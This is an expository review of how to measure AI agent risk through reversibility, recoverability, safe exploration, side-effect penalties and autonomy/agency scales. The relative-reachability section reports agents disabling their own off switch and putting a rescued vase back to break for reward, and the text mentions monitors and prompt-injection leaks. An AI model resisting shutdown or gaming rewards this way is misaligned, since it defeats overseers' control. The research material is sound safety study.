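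The company can calculate the ratio before the agent starts, but the ratio only counts tools and doesn't reflect how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues use it to conclude that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that cannot be fully undone. In this example, that would be at least 15 in a run of 40 steps. But the agent might spend 37 steps reading and drafting and only three on such actions, sending two emails and erasing one record. The prediction holds only if the agent uses its riskier tools at least in proportion to their number.

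The company could also raise the ratio without making anything safer. Adding eight search tools would bring it to 13/16, or 0.81, but the agent could still erase the record. Counting calls instead of tools is not obviously better. Only one of Agent A's 400 calls is irreversible, so Agent A could score as high as 99.75% on a day when that call deleted the database.

Zhai and colleagues tested their theory on simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel. Partway through, the user changed the request so that it contradicted something the agent had already done. Their method undoes the agent's work only as far back as the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new request. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps. Compensating for everything and starting again scored 3.17 but discarded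 an average of 11.41 steps.

The method did clearly worse when some tools were hard to undo, but it did not get steadily worse as their share grew, as the theory might suggest it would. Compared with an agent that knew the final request from the beginning, it scored 0.19 points lower when every tool was in class I or R, 0.77 lower at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 lower at 0.5 and 0.44 lower at 0.25.

### Compensation without restoration

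Database researchers were already studying compensable actions in the 1980s. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, and may lock the records involved until it finishes. That works badly for a transaction that lasts hours or days, because everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately. They called the sequence a saga. For every step except the last, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs the compensations for the finished steps in reverse order:

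T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

For example, an agent booking a trip might reserve a flight and a hotel and then find that no rental car is available. The system would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

Canceling the booking does not return the airline's database to its earlier state. Suppose the flight had 50 reservations before the agent booked, and two other customers have booked since, bringing the total to 53. The compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 52. Restoring the old figure of 50 would erase the other customers' reservations. Restoring a snapshot of any shared system carries the same risk. Agent B avoids it only because nobody else works in its container. Canceling also comes too late for people who have already reacted to the booking, such as a traveler who saw a full flight and took the train.

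Garcia-Molina and Salem thought that programmers could compensate for many actions that are hard to undo. For example, a second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a stop-payment order can cancel a check. But they said that some actions, such as firing a missile, might be impossible to compensate for.

A saga can include one irreversible action if it comes last, because the last step needs no compensating transaction. This is a good reason to have an agent finish all its checks before it erases a record or sends a payment. But the guarantee covers only work that stops partway, which limits its value for oversight. If the agent books every part of a trip to the wrong city, the saga still counts as successful. A person can still use the cancellation functions, but only after someone notices the mistake.

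### What the ability to undo is worth

Economists have a separate argument for treating irreversible decisions with special care. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) consider choices such as whether to build on natural land. The owner of a forest can clear it later, but can't bring it back once it is gone. If the owner expects to learn more about the forest's value, waiting lets them use that information while both choices are still open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

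Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher later acknowledged that he had used averages this way.

A small example shows why averages mislead. Suppose an agent's action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 12 otherwise.

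| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the action | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Someone can undo a bad result for a net loss of 1 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 | 5.6 |
| The owner learns the result before deciding | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6.0 |

Reversibility is worth 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4. Quasi-option value in the strict sense comes from learning before acting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as E[max] − max[E], the expected result of choosing after learning minus the best expected result of choosing now. Here it is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. The ability to undo provides all of this except 0.4, the expected cost of undoing.

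Reversibility can also change which decision is right. If the chance of success fell to 0.5, the irreversible action would have an expected value of −1, and a sensible owner would forbid it. If the same action could be undone, its expected value would be 4.5. This is the economic case for giving an agent more freedom where its actions are reversible.

In environmental economics the argument usually favors waiting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or miss the opportunity altogether. An agent with a working undo function can act immediately and let its owner learn afterwards. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes paying a premium to keep flexibility while new information arrives. In the example, a company should be willing to pay up to 4.4 per action for the backups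 that make undo possible.

The benefit of being able to undo an action varies by case. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open while learning more, mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. For agents, too, a good estimate of the possible damage may matter more than a detailed treatment of reversibility. The benefit also disappears if the owner never learns the result of the action.

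### Four objections

A reversible action can do severe harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent switches off the patient alarms in a hospital ward, a nurse can switch them back on with one command, but a patient may have died in the meantime. Defenders of the measure can reply that only the setting was reversible, and that a proper assessment would class the action as irreversible because of its effect on patients. I think they are right, but judging actions by their effects makes the measure harder to use, because nobody can tell an action's effects from the name of a tool.

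Harm also often grows with time. In the economic example, if the losses before the undo were 9 instead of 1, reversibility would be worth only 0.4 × (12 − 9), or 1.2. Holding back an action's effects until someone has reviewed them avoids this problem but adds a delay.

Many irreversible actions are trivial. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. An agent that emails "thanks" to a colleague can't unsend the message, and a count of irreversible actions weights that email the same as deleting a database. Reversibility therefore can't measure risk without some estimate of the possible loss. One fix is to count only irreversible losses above a certain size. Another is to score stakes alongside reversibility, as the Partnership on AI does. Ghanem's rule gives no clear level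 for a harmless, easily checked action that nobody can undo. The action is only one condition short of full autonomy, which puts it at level 3, but its low reversibility also fits the description of level 2.

Small reversible steps can add up to a change that nobody can undo. If an agent renames a few product categories every day for six months, anyone could reverse a single change, but by the end the staff will have learned the new names and other software will depend on them. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a related problem, cascading rollbacks, in sagas whose parts run in parallel. If a saved state in one part depends on a step in another, undoing that step can make the saved state useless. Small chances of failure also accumulate. If each of 400 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of reversing cleanly, the chance that all of them do is about 67%.

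The best reply is to assess the state of the whole system as well as each action. Control theorists do this when they ask whether any course of action leads back to an acceptable state. Restoring a snapshot avoids reversing 400 steps one by one, although in a shared system it may erase other people's work. A nearly complete reversal may also be enough for many purposes. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm compares reversal to cleaning up spilled flour, where most of it comes up easily but the last particles are almost impossible to find.

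Being able to undo an action also doesn't help if nobody notices that something is wrong. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people might take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. Even when repair is still possible, delay means more work is lost. In a simulation by Zhai and colleagues, their method discarded an average of 0.49 steps when the user's correction came just after the first hard-to-undo action, 1.28 when it came about 90% of the way through the task, and 2.10 when it came after all such actions. In the economic example, if people notice only a share q of bad results in time, reversibility is worth 4.4 × q, or 1.1 if they notice one in four.

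Defenders can accept this and still argue that reversibility gives people more time to notice mistakes. Instead of having to catch a mistake before it takes effect, people have the whole recovery window, the time after an action starts during which someone can still stop or undo its effect. That leaves time for a customer's complaint or a failed monthly reconciliation to reveal a mistake that no reviewer foresaw. Srikumar, who leads the Partnership on AI's safety program, makes a similar point about monitoring in a co-written article for Tech Policy Press: constraining an agent relies on people predicting its failures, while monitoring is meant for the failures they can't predict.

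The economic example allows a rough comparison between undo and approval prompts. If a reviewer catches and refuses one bad action in four, and each refusal prevents a loss of 12, review is worth 0.4 × 0.25 × 12, or 1.2 per action. If nobody reviews actions beforehand, but complaints reveal four bad results in five within the recovery window, undo is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 11, or about 3.5 per action. A reviewer would have to catch 73% of bad actions to do as well. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the length of the window, because undo is worth nothing if the window closes after ten minutes and the complaints arrive the next day.

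## What control theory means by recoverable

Whether someone can still repair a mistake depends on the situation it has created as well as the action that caused it. In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as cars, aircraft and robots, a state is recoverable if some available course of action leads from it back to an acceptable state. This is looser than reversibility, because the system doesn't have to return to where it was. For example, a driver who brakes in time to avoid a wall is safe, even though the car hasn't gone back to where it started.

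### States, controls and a braking car

Control theorists describe a system by its state, its controls and its dynamics. The state is everything needed to predict what the system can do next. The controls are the choices open to whoever is steering, and the dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and the chosen control into the next state. The designer also specifies a set K of acceptable states.

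Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed. The only control is the brake, which can slow the car at up to 8 meters per second squared. Every state in which the car has not hit the wall is acceptable. At full braking, the car stops within v²/16 meters, where v is its speed in meters per second. At 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), that is 25 meters.

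| Set | Definition | The car at 20 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable set | Every state the system could be in after a given time | Starting 40 meters from the wall, the car is 20 to 24 meters away after one second |
| Viability kernel of K | Every state from which some choice of controls keeps the system in K forever | More than 25 meters from the wall |
| Viable-capture basin within time T | Every state from which some choice of controls reaches a safe target by time T without leaving K on the way | If the target is a standstill, more than 25 meters for T = 3 seconds, and no distance at all for T = 2 seconds, because stopping takes 2.5 |

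The second and third sets come from viability theory. In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) defines them for systems without controls and notes that the methods extend to systems with controls. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) gives a version in which a manager chooses a control at every time step. The set of starting states from which the system can stay acceptable can only shrink as the required time increases, while the set from which it can reach the target can only grow as more time is allowed.

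A car 20 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second is in an acceptable state because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the viability kernel. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car will hit the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 meters per second. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes such states, in which a system can avoid immediate failure but will certainly fail later, and gives a procedure for finding them. The procedure starts with every state that has at least one action that doesn't cause immediate failure. It discards actions that lead outside this set, then states with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the viability kernel.

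Whether a system can recover also depends on what the safe target is. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses the example of ducklings in a nest, where they can stay forever without swimming. A parked car is safe in the same way, but a hovering helicopter is not, because somebody has to keep flying it.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates these sets when something outside the controller's command also affects the system. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the calculation as a game between two players. One chooses the control, and the other chooses whichever disturbance is worst for the first player, such as the wind or the path of another aircraft. Working backward from the end of the period, the method gives each state a score for how far from the target the system will finish if both players do their best. The sign of the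 score shows whether the system reaches the target.

If the target is dangerous, such as two aircraft coming within five miles of each other, the method finds the states to avoid. If the target is safe, the method finds the states from which the controller can reach it whatever the disturbance. Suppose patches of ice could reduce the car's braking to 4 meters per second squared. In the worst case the car needs 50 meters to stop, so a driver 40 meters from the wall can no longer count on stopping in time. On a dry road, the same driver would have 15 meters to spare.

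The main drawback is that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. With 100 possible values for each variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 states to score, and six variables would give a trillion.

### Why an action alone is not recoverable

Suppose a company has a database and one backup. If an agent deletes the database, the company can recover only if the backup still exists, though the agent's command is the same either way. Deleting the backup first loses no live data and might look like routine tidying, but it moves the company into a state where it could no longer recover from losing the database.

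Recoverability also depends on who or what is in control. Suppose the car is 40 meters from the wall and moving at 20 meters per second. An automatic brake that takes 0.2 seconds to respond stops the car 11 meters short of the wall. From the same state and with the same brakes, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond covers 30 meters before braking and hits the wall at about 15 meters per second. Likewise, an employee who lacks the authority to restore a deleted database can't recover it, even if the backup is perfect.

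Recovery also depends on time. The driver has 15 meters to spare, which the car covers in 0.75 seconds. This recovery window ends while the car is still moving normally. A reversibility label such as "compensable" or "irreversible" is therefore a judgment about an action taken in a particular state, with a particular person available to respond within a particular time. Labels are still useful where those conditions rarely change, as in a sandbox that takes regular snapshots.

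### Exploring without getting stuck

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding good results, which works poorly when an error can be permanent. Most exploration algorithms of the early 2010s avoided this problem by assuming that the environment was ergodic, meaning that the agent could get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption; for example, a robot helicopter that has crashed can't fly back to where it started.

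Their alternative is to require a way back. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home with probability at least δ when somebody recalls it at time T:

P(the agent gets home by following the return policy from wherever it is at time T) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

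Moldovan and Abbeel show that whether an action is safe depends on what the agent does next and how often, so labeling states or actions as safe isn't enough. In one of their examples, two policies take the same action in the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end up in a trap.

The definition also requires a single return policy that works across the possibilities the agent can't tell apart, because the existence of a way back isn't enough if the agent can't identify it. In a second example, the agent knows that one of two routes leads home, but not which one. An engineer with two backups, one of them corrupt, would be in a similar position if restoring the wrong one overwrote the other.

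Checking whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a condition that is easier to check but stricter, so their agent sometimes refuses safe moves. They tested it in a simulation of a Mars rover that could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, which makes many craters easy to enter and impossible to leave. Signals from Earth took 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the rover could travel about 20 meters in that time, so an operator who saw a crater ahead might have been too late to keep the rover out of it.

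A rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 units when the rover required a 98% chance of being able to return, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. Requiring a way back therefore helped the rover explore, though the strictest requirement helped least. Later work, including *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), reduced the computation needed for such guarantees.

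### Relative reachability

A rule that asks only whether the agent can return treats all irreversible actions alike, so breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Counting irreversible actions has the same weakness, since a trivial email counts as much as a deleted database. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by measuring how many states an action puts out of reach and subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward, instead of forbidding irreversible actions. The agent can then break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, but it still has a reason to walk around a vase.

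The penalty compares the agent's current state, s_t, with a baseline state, s′_t, such as the one that would exist if the agent had just done nothing. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. In its simplest form it is the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states s:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. The "max" means that the agent pays for losing access to states but earns no credit for gaining it.

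Suppose five squares in a row are, from left to right, C, B, A, a raised ledge and a pit. The agent starts on the ledge and can step down to A or into the pit, but can't climb back up. It can move freely among A, B and C. From the ledge it can reach all five squares, so R is 1 for each.

| Move from the ledge | Squares still in reach | Squares lost | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for being unable to return |
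|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step down to A | A, B, C | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1 |
| Step into the pit | Pit | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1 |

Both steps are irreversible, but stepping into the pit carries twice the penalty. A discounted version also penalizes changes that take time to reverse. If each step needed to reach a square multiplies its reachability, R, by 0.9, a move from A to B reduces the reachability of A from 1 to 0.9 and brings C closer. The penalty is 0.1/5, or 0.02.

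Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would stay forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Either push made the exact starting position unreachable, so the simpler penalty gave the agent no reason to avoid the corner, and the agent failed with every choice of baseline. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

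The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent counted the eaten dish as an irreversible loss and took it off the belt. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and simulating both cases forward to include delayed effects.

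Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation, in 2019. It replaces the list of states with a set of possible goals and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve each one. Unlike the basic form of relative reachability, it penalizes gains as well as losses. It would therefore penalize an agent for acquiring a powerful new credential, even if the agent damaged nothing.

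That difference affects human control. Krakovna and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent could disable its own off switch. With both measures, and with the baseline in which the agent never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. An agent can evidently preserve options and still resist oversight, perhaps because staying switched on gives it more options. But penalizing every change can also discourage improvements that people want.

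### Leave No Trace

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes the method with the most direct bearing on human intervention. It is meant to let robots practice a task without a person putting everything back after each attempt. The method trains two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task and earns the usual reward. The reset policy tries to restore the starting conditions and earns more reward the closer it gets. The two take turns, so after the forward policy tries to push a puck toward a goal, the reset policy tries to push it back.

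The reset policy can also block actions. During training it learns an estimate, Q_reset(s, a), of how well a reset would go if the agent took action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the estimate is the probability of success. Before each forward action, the agent compares the estimate with a threshold, Q_min. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent takes an action if the estimated chance of a successful reset is 70%. If the chance is 20%, the agent abandons the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. As the agent gets better at returning, it can safely visit more states.

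These estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of estimators, usually 20. In most experiments, the agent aborted if any estimate fell below the threshold. If the reset policy still failed N times in a row, the agent called for a hard reset, in which a person would restore the starting conditions by hand.

The number of hard resets was one of the main measures of success. In a simple grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In the puck-pushing simulation, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than a conventionally trained one but eventually earned as much reward, with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah learning to run along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned substantially more reward, probably because it spent less practice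 time at the bottom of the cliff.

Intervention rate and reversibility improve together in this work. Each hard reset is a human intervention, and the agent needs fewer resets because it stays in states where it can undo its own actions.

But hard resets can also fall for a less reassuring reason, which is that the agent is allowed more failed attempts (N) before it calls for help. On the puck task, allowing four attempts instead of one cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than 25%. Some of the extra attempts presumably succeeded, but an agent that is truly stuck only waits longer for help.

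Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a hard reset. They also count every hard reset equally, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were simulations, where the distance between the scene and its starting state could be measured exactly, while a real robot has to judge it from noisy sensors.

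### What has followed

These methods date from 2012 to 2019 and come from small simulated worlds. Later researchers made the link to human intervention more explicit. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the intervention rate as an adjustable training setting. Conventional training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, often after only seconds or minutes of practice. The paper suggests one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours to few days. It treats reversibility as a separate property of the environment and lets the agent ask for help where some states are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains agents to avoid irreversible states to minimize the number of human interventions.

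Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that calculate reachable sets for a robot or car and reject any plan that could take it outside the safe region. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, before allowing an agent's next action, searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo it. The paper cites *Leave no Trace* as a predecessor of this method.

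*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tests whether a safety system does better by steering an agent back to safety than by refusing a dangerous action. Its system, ReGuard, trains a monitor together with a fallback policy, so that the monitor intervenes while the fallback still has time to work. The researchers compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing safety filter that only refuses. Adding a separate recovery policy to LlamaGuard didn't substantially increase the share of tasks completed safely, because LlamaGuard couldn't reliably detect danger early enough for the policy to help.

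### The recovery window and the speed of human response

The same condition applies to people. A person can prevent lasting harm only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting together take less time than the recovery window, W:

t_notice + t_decide + t_act < W

The driver in the earlier example took 1.5 seconds to respond, but the window was only 0.75 seconds. With software, the window may be too short for any human response, as when an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. It may also last for weeks if good backups exist. With an approval prompt, the agent waits, and the window doesn't open until the person agrees.

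Intervention and reversibility measures cover different parts of this inequality. Unattended run time helps estimate how long a person might take to notice a problem, and reversibility determines how long they have to undo it. Agent A's longest unattended stretch is 12 minutes, which is too long to catch a deletion that becomes permanent in seconds. Agent B's 6-hour stretch is harmless if its snapshots last a week.

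Suppose instead that Agent B's container takes snapshots just as often but keeps only the last 12, which cover two hours. If an error occurs at a random moment in the six-hour stretch and nobody notices until the end, there is a two-in-three chance that every remaining snapshot contains it, which makes the error permanent.

Average response times can mislead in the same way. If people notice nine out of ten errors within an hour and the tenth after a week, the average is less than 18 hours. If backups are kept for 24 hours, one error in ten would be permanent, even though the average response time is shorter than that.

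A simple model combines the amount of irreversible activity with the quality of review. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result:

lasting losses per day = irreversible calls per day × share that are wrong × share of errors that nobody catches in time

Agent A makes one irreversible call a day. Assume that every call raises an approval prompt and that 1% of the calls are wrong. Agent B's calls can all be undone as long as people notice its errors before the last good snapshot expires. In the final row, Agent B may send one email a day outside its container without review. Assume that 1% of those emails are wrong too.

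| Case | Calculation | Lasting losses per day | Average interval between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, reviewer catches 90% of errors | 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Agent A, reviewer catches 30% of errors | 1 × 0.01 × 0.7 | 0.007 | 143 days |
| Agent B, errors noticed in time | 0 × 0.01 | 0 | None expected |
| Agent B with one unreviewed email a day | 1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 | 100 days |

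Agent A's intervention rate is the same in both of its rows because the reviewer answers 80 prompts a day in each. Its losses are seven times as frequent with the less careful reviewer, and approval fatigue could cause that drop in care. Agent B's intervention rate doesn't change when it gains the ability to send email, but its expected losses rise from zero to more than Agent A's with either reviewer.

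Measuring only reversibility would detect the change in Agent B but not the difference between Agent A's reviewers. Once Agent B can send its email, one in every 400 calls by each agent is irreversible.

Which calls raise a prompt can matter more than the reviewer's skill. Suppose Agent A's irreversible call is no more likely to raise a prompt than any other, so a person sees it only one time in five. Even with the careful reviewer, the expected loss is 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 0.0082 a day, which is higher than the loss with a careless reviewer who always sees the call.

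The model includes how often losses happen but not how large they are. If losing the database costs $1 million and a bad email costs $1,000, Agent A's expected loss is $1,000 a day with the careful reviewer, while Agent B's is $10 a day with email. Agent B would cause lasting losses ten times as often as Agent A but would still be much safer.

### Where software agents depart from the theory

The theory works well for the car because two numbers describe its state and the laws of physics determine how they change. There is no agreed list of variables for a company's files, accounts, customers and staff. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) have engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts instead, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory. They use logs to estimate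 how each type of tool call changes these facts. A filter then permits only certain calls in each state, and the method calculates an upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm within a set number of steps. This limit holds for any agent behind the filter.

The limit covers the worst possible sequence of permitted calls, so it still applies if the company switches to another model. In a test with seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models, the filter prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. The HALT action is always available and hands control to a person. A filter that permits nothing else would reduce the calculated risk to zero, but the agent would never do any work. Baheri and Wei therefore look for a filter that forbids as little as possible while keeping the risk at or below a chosen level.

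The guarantee depends on the chosen facts capturing everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei calculate that if some part of the history omitted from those facts can change the probabilities of a call's possible results by up to η, the limit rises by as much as η × T/2 over T steps. Over 400 steps, an η of only 0.001, too small to notice in a single step, could add 0.2, or 20 percentage points, to the calculated risk, which could make the guarantee worthless.

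Engineers must also list every possible result of each call. The limit is invalid if they leave one out, whereas listing too many only makes it looser. Where the logs contain too few examples of a call, the method uses the worst of the listed results. This is prudent, but it makes the method least informative about rare actions, which may be the ones that matter most.

Baheri and Wei also assume that stopping is always safe. That is true for many office tasks, but an agent that stops halfway through a payroll run may leave half the staff unpaid.

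Other people are the hardest part of an agent's environment to model, because they edit the same files, react to messages and make plans around what the agent has done. Baheri and Wei's method excludes environments that adapt to which agent is acting, so it can't cover a customer who responds differently after learning that a message came from an AI. The worst-case approach in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would treat people as opponents, but hardly any email is recoverable if every recipient might do the most damaging thing possible with it. Using people's average behavior instead would require data that most companies don't have.

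A company can still test part of its recoverability without modeling any of this. It can delete a copy of a database without warning the staff, then time how long they take to notice and restore it.

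## The case for scoring what an agent can do separately from how it is supervised

Whether an agent can delete a database depends on its tools and credentials, while how quickly staff notice and restore the database depends on how closely they watch the agent. Some researchers argue that these two properties need separate scores instead of a single "autonomy" score that combines them. Separate scores would show that Agent A can do more and Agent B works with less supervision, without anyone having to decide which is more autonomous overall.

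### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy (independence from the user) from agency (the capacity to form an intention and act on it). In practice, agency depends largely on tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore control an agent either by removing a tool or by having it consult its user more often.

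Reid and colleagues locate these controls in different software. The harness can include approval checkpoints, which govern autonomy, while the scaffold, which connects the model to tools and services, can expand the available actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives companies similar advice. It ties an agent's "action-space" to its tools and permissions, and its autonomy to its instructions and the level of human involvement. One example is a software agent that can read any file without asking but can't change anything. Another is an agent that can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step.

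Some products use one setting to control both what an agent can do and when it asks the user. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents and calls the software's permission modes "coarse autonomy levels". The read-only mode denies the agent any tool that changes something. The workspace-write mode allows controlled file edits and prompts the user before broad shell or network actions.

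### Two five-level scales

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) proposes a scale for autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues' five user roles, and a matching scale for agency. Both are intended for regulated work such as public administration.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Reason and draft from material it is given |
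| 2 | Collaborator | Use safe local tools, such as sandboxed code |
| 3 | Consultant | Read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | Approver | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records |
| 5 | Observer | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions |

Reversibility separates the top two levels of agency. Safin and Balta argue that it is a property of the action, because it depends on how the tool works and what it takes to undo the action, not on who gives permission. For example, a manager's approval of a payment doesn't make the money easier to recover.

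Agent A is at level 4 for autonomy because it pauses for approval before some actions, and at level 5 for agency because its credential lets it delete a live database and the backups. Agent B is higher on autonomy, at level 5, but only at level 2 for agency because it can't affect any system outside its container.

Given these positions, Agent A seems less closely controlled than one would expect from its 80 daily prompts. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" as a powerful agent that acts only when an operator triggers each step. Agent A makes 320 calls a day without asking, so it is closer to their "transformative agent", which takes consequential actions on its own and which they consider the hardest kind to deploy.

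The two scales are separate but linked. When people have fewer chances to correct errors, an agent is reliable only if its owner limits what it can do. Safin and Balta illustrate this with curves joining combinations of autonomy and agency that would be equally workable, but they sketched the curves without a formula.

The boundary between the scales is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In write staging, one of Safin and Balta's design methods, the agent writes to a draft that becomes official only in a later step. They count this as reducing agency from level 5 to level 4. Where a record system doesn't support drafts, they suggest a separate staging layer in which a person commits the final version. But that person does the same job as an approver, so that step could count as a limit on either agency or autonomy.

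Judgments about reversibility can also move an agent up or down the scale. Safin and Balta put email at level 4 in a system that forwards documents to the responsible department, partly because recipients can catch a misdirected item. IMDA gives email to outside parties as an example of an action that isn't easily reversed. Both judgments are reasonable in context, but they leave it unclear whether Agent B would rise to level 4 or level 5 if it could send one email a day.

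### Counting and weighting tools

The simplest way to measure an action space is to count the tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools made up 36% of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads record installations, so they are only a rough guide to how often agents use a tool.

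Counting tools can mislead, because an agent may be able to do more with one tool that controls a web browser than with a hundred that each look up one kind of record. Stein therefore also classified tools by generality. Tools that open an unconstrained environment, such as a browser, made up 14% of the collection and 45% of downloads. Stein measured stakes with a survey that asks American workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. This assigns stakes to occupations rather than actions, so a tool that reads a bank balance could score the same as one that empties the account.

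Weighting by permission addresses part of this problem. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) suggest example weights for each operation on each resource: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's permissions). In their main example, a coding assistant is asked to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository, a shared folder of code. The task needs two read-only tools. With one common type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. If the user can open 20 repositories, read and write access to all of them scores 20 × (1 + 3), or 80, while the read access the task needs scores 1.

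The weights depend on the type of operation, not on the value of what it affects. Suppose Agent A can read, write and administer both the live database and its backups, and Agent B can do the same only to a copy of the database. Agent A scores 2 × (1 + 3 + 9), or 26, and Agent B scores 13. This two-to-one ratio understates the difference between destroying a business's records and destroying a copy. Parkinson and colleagues say that their costs are not estimates of loss.

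Parkinson and colleagues also argue that danger often comes from combinations of abilities. An agent that reads untrusted text, holds private data and can send messages or change outside systems could leak the data after a prompt injection, even though each ability is harmless alone. Their proposal multiplies the cost of new permissions by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent would then have. With one of the three abilities the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third outright. An ability still counts after the agent gives it up, because what the agent has read may remain in its memory. The proposal is a design, and they leave open how well it would work in practice.

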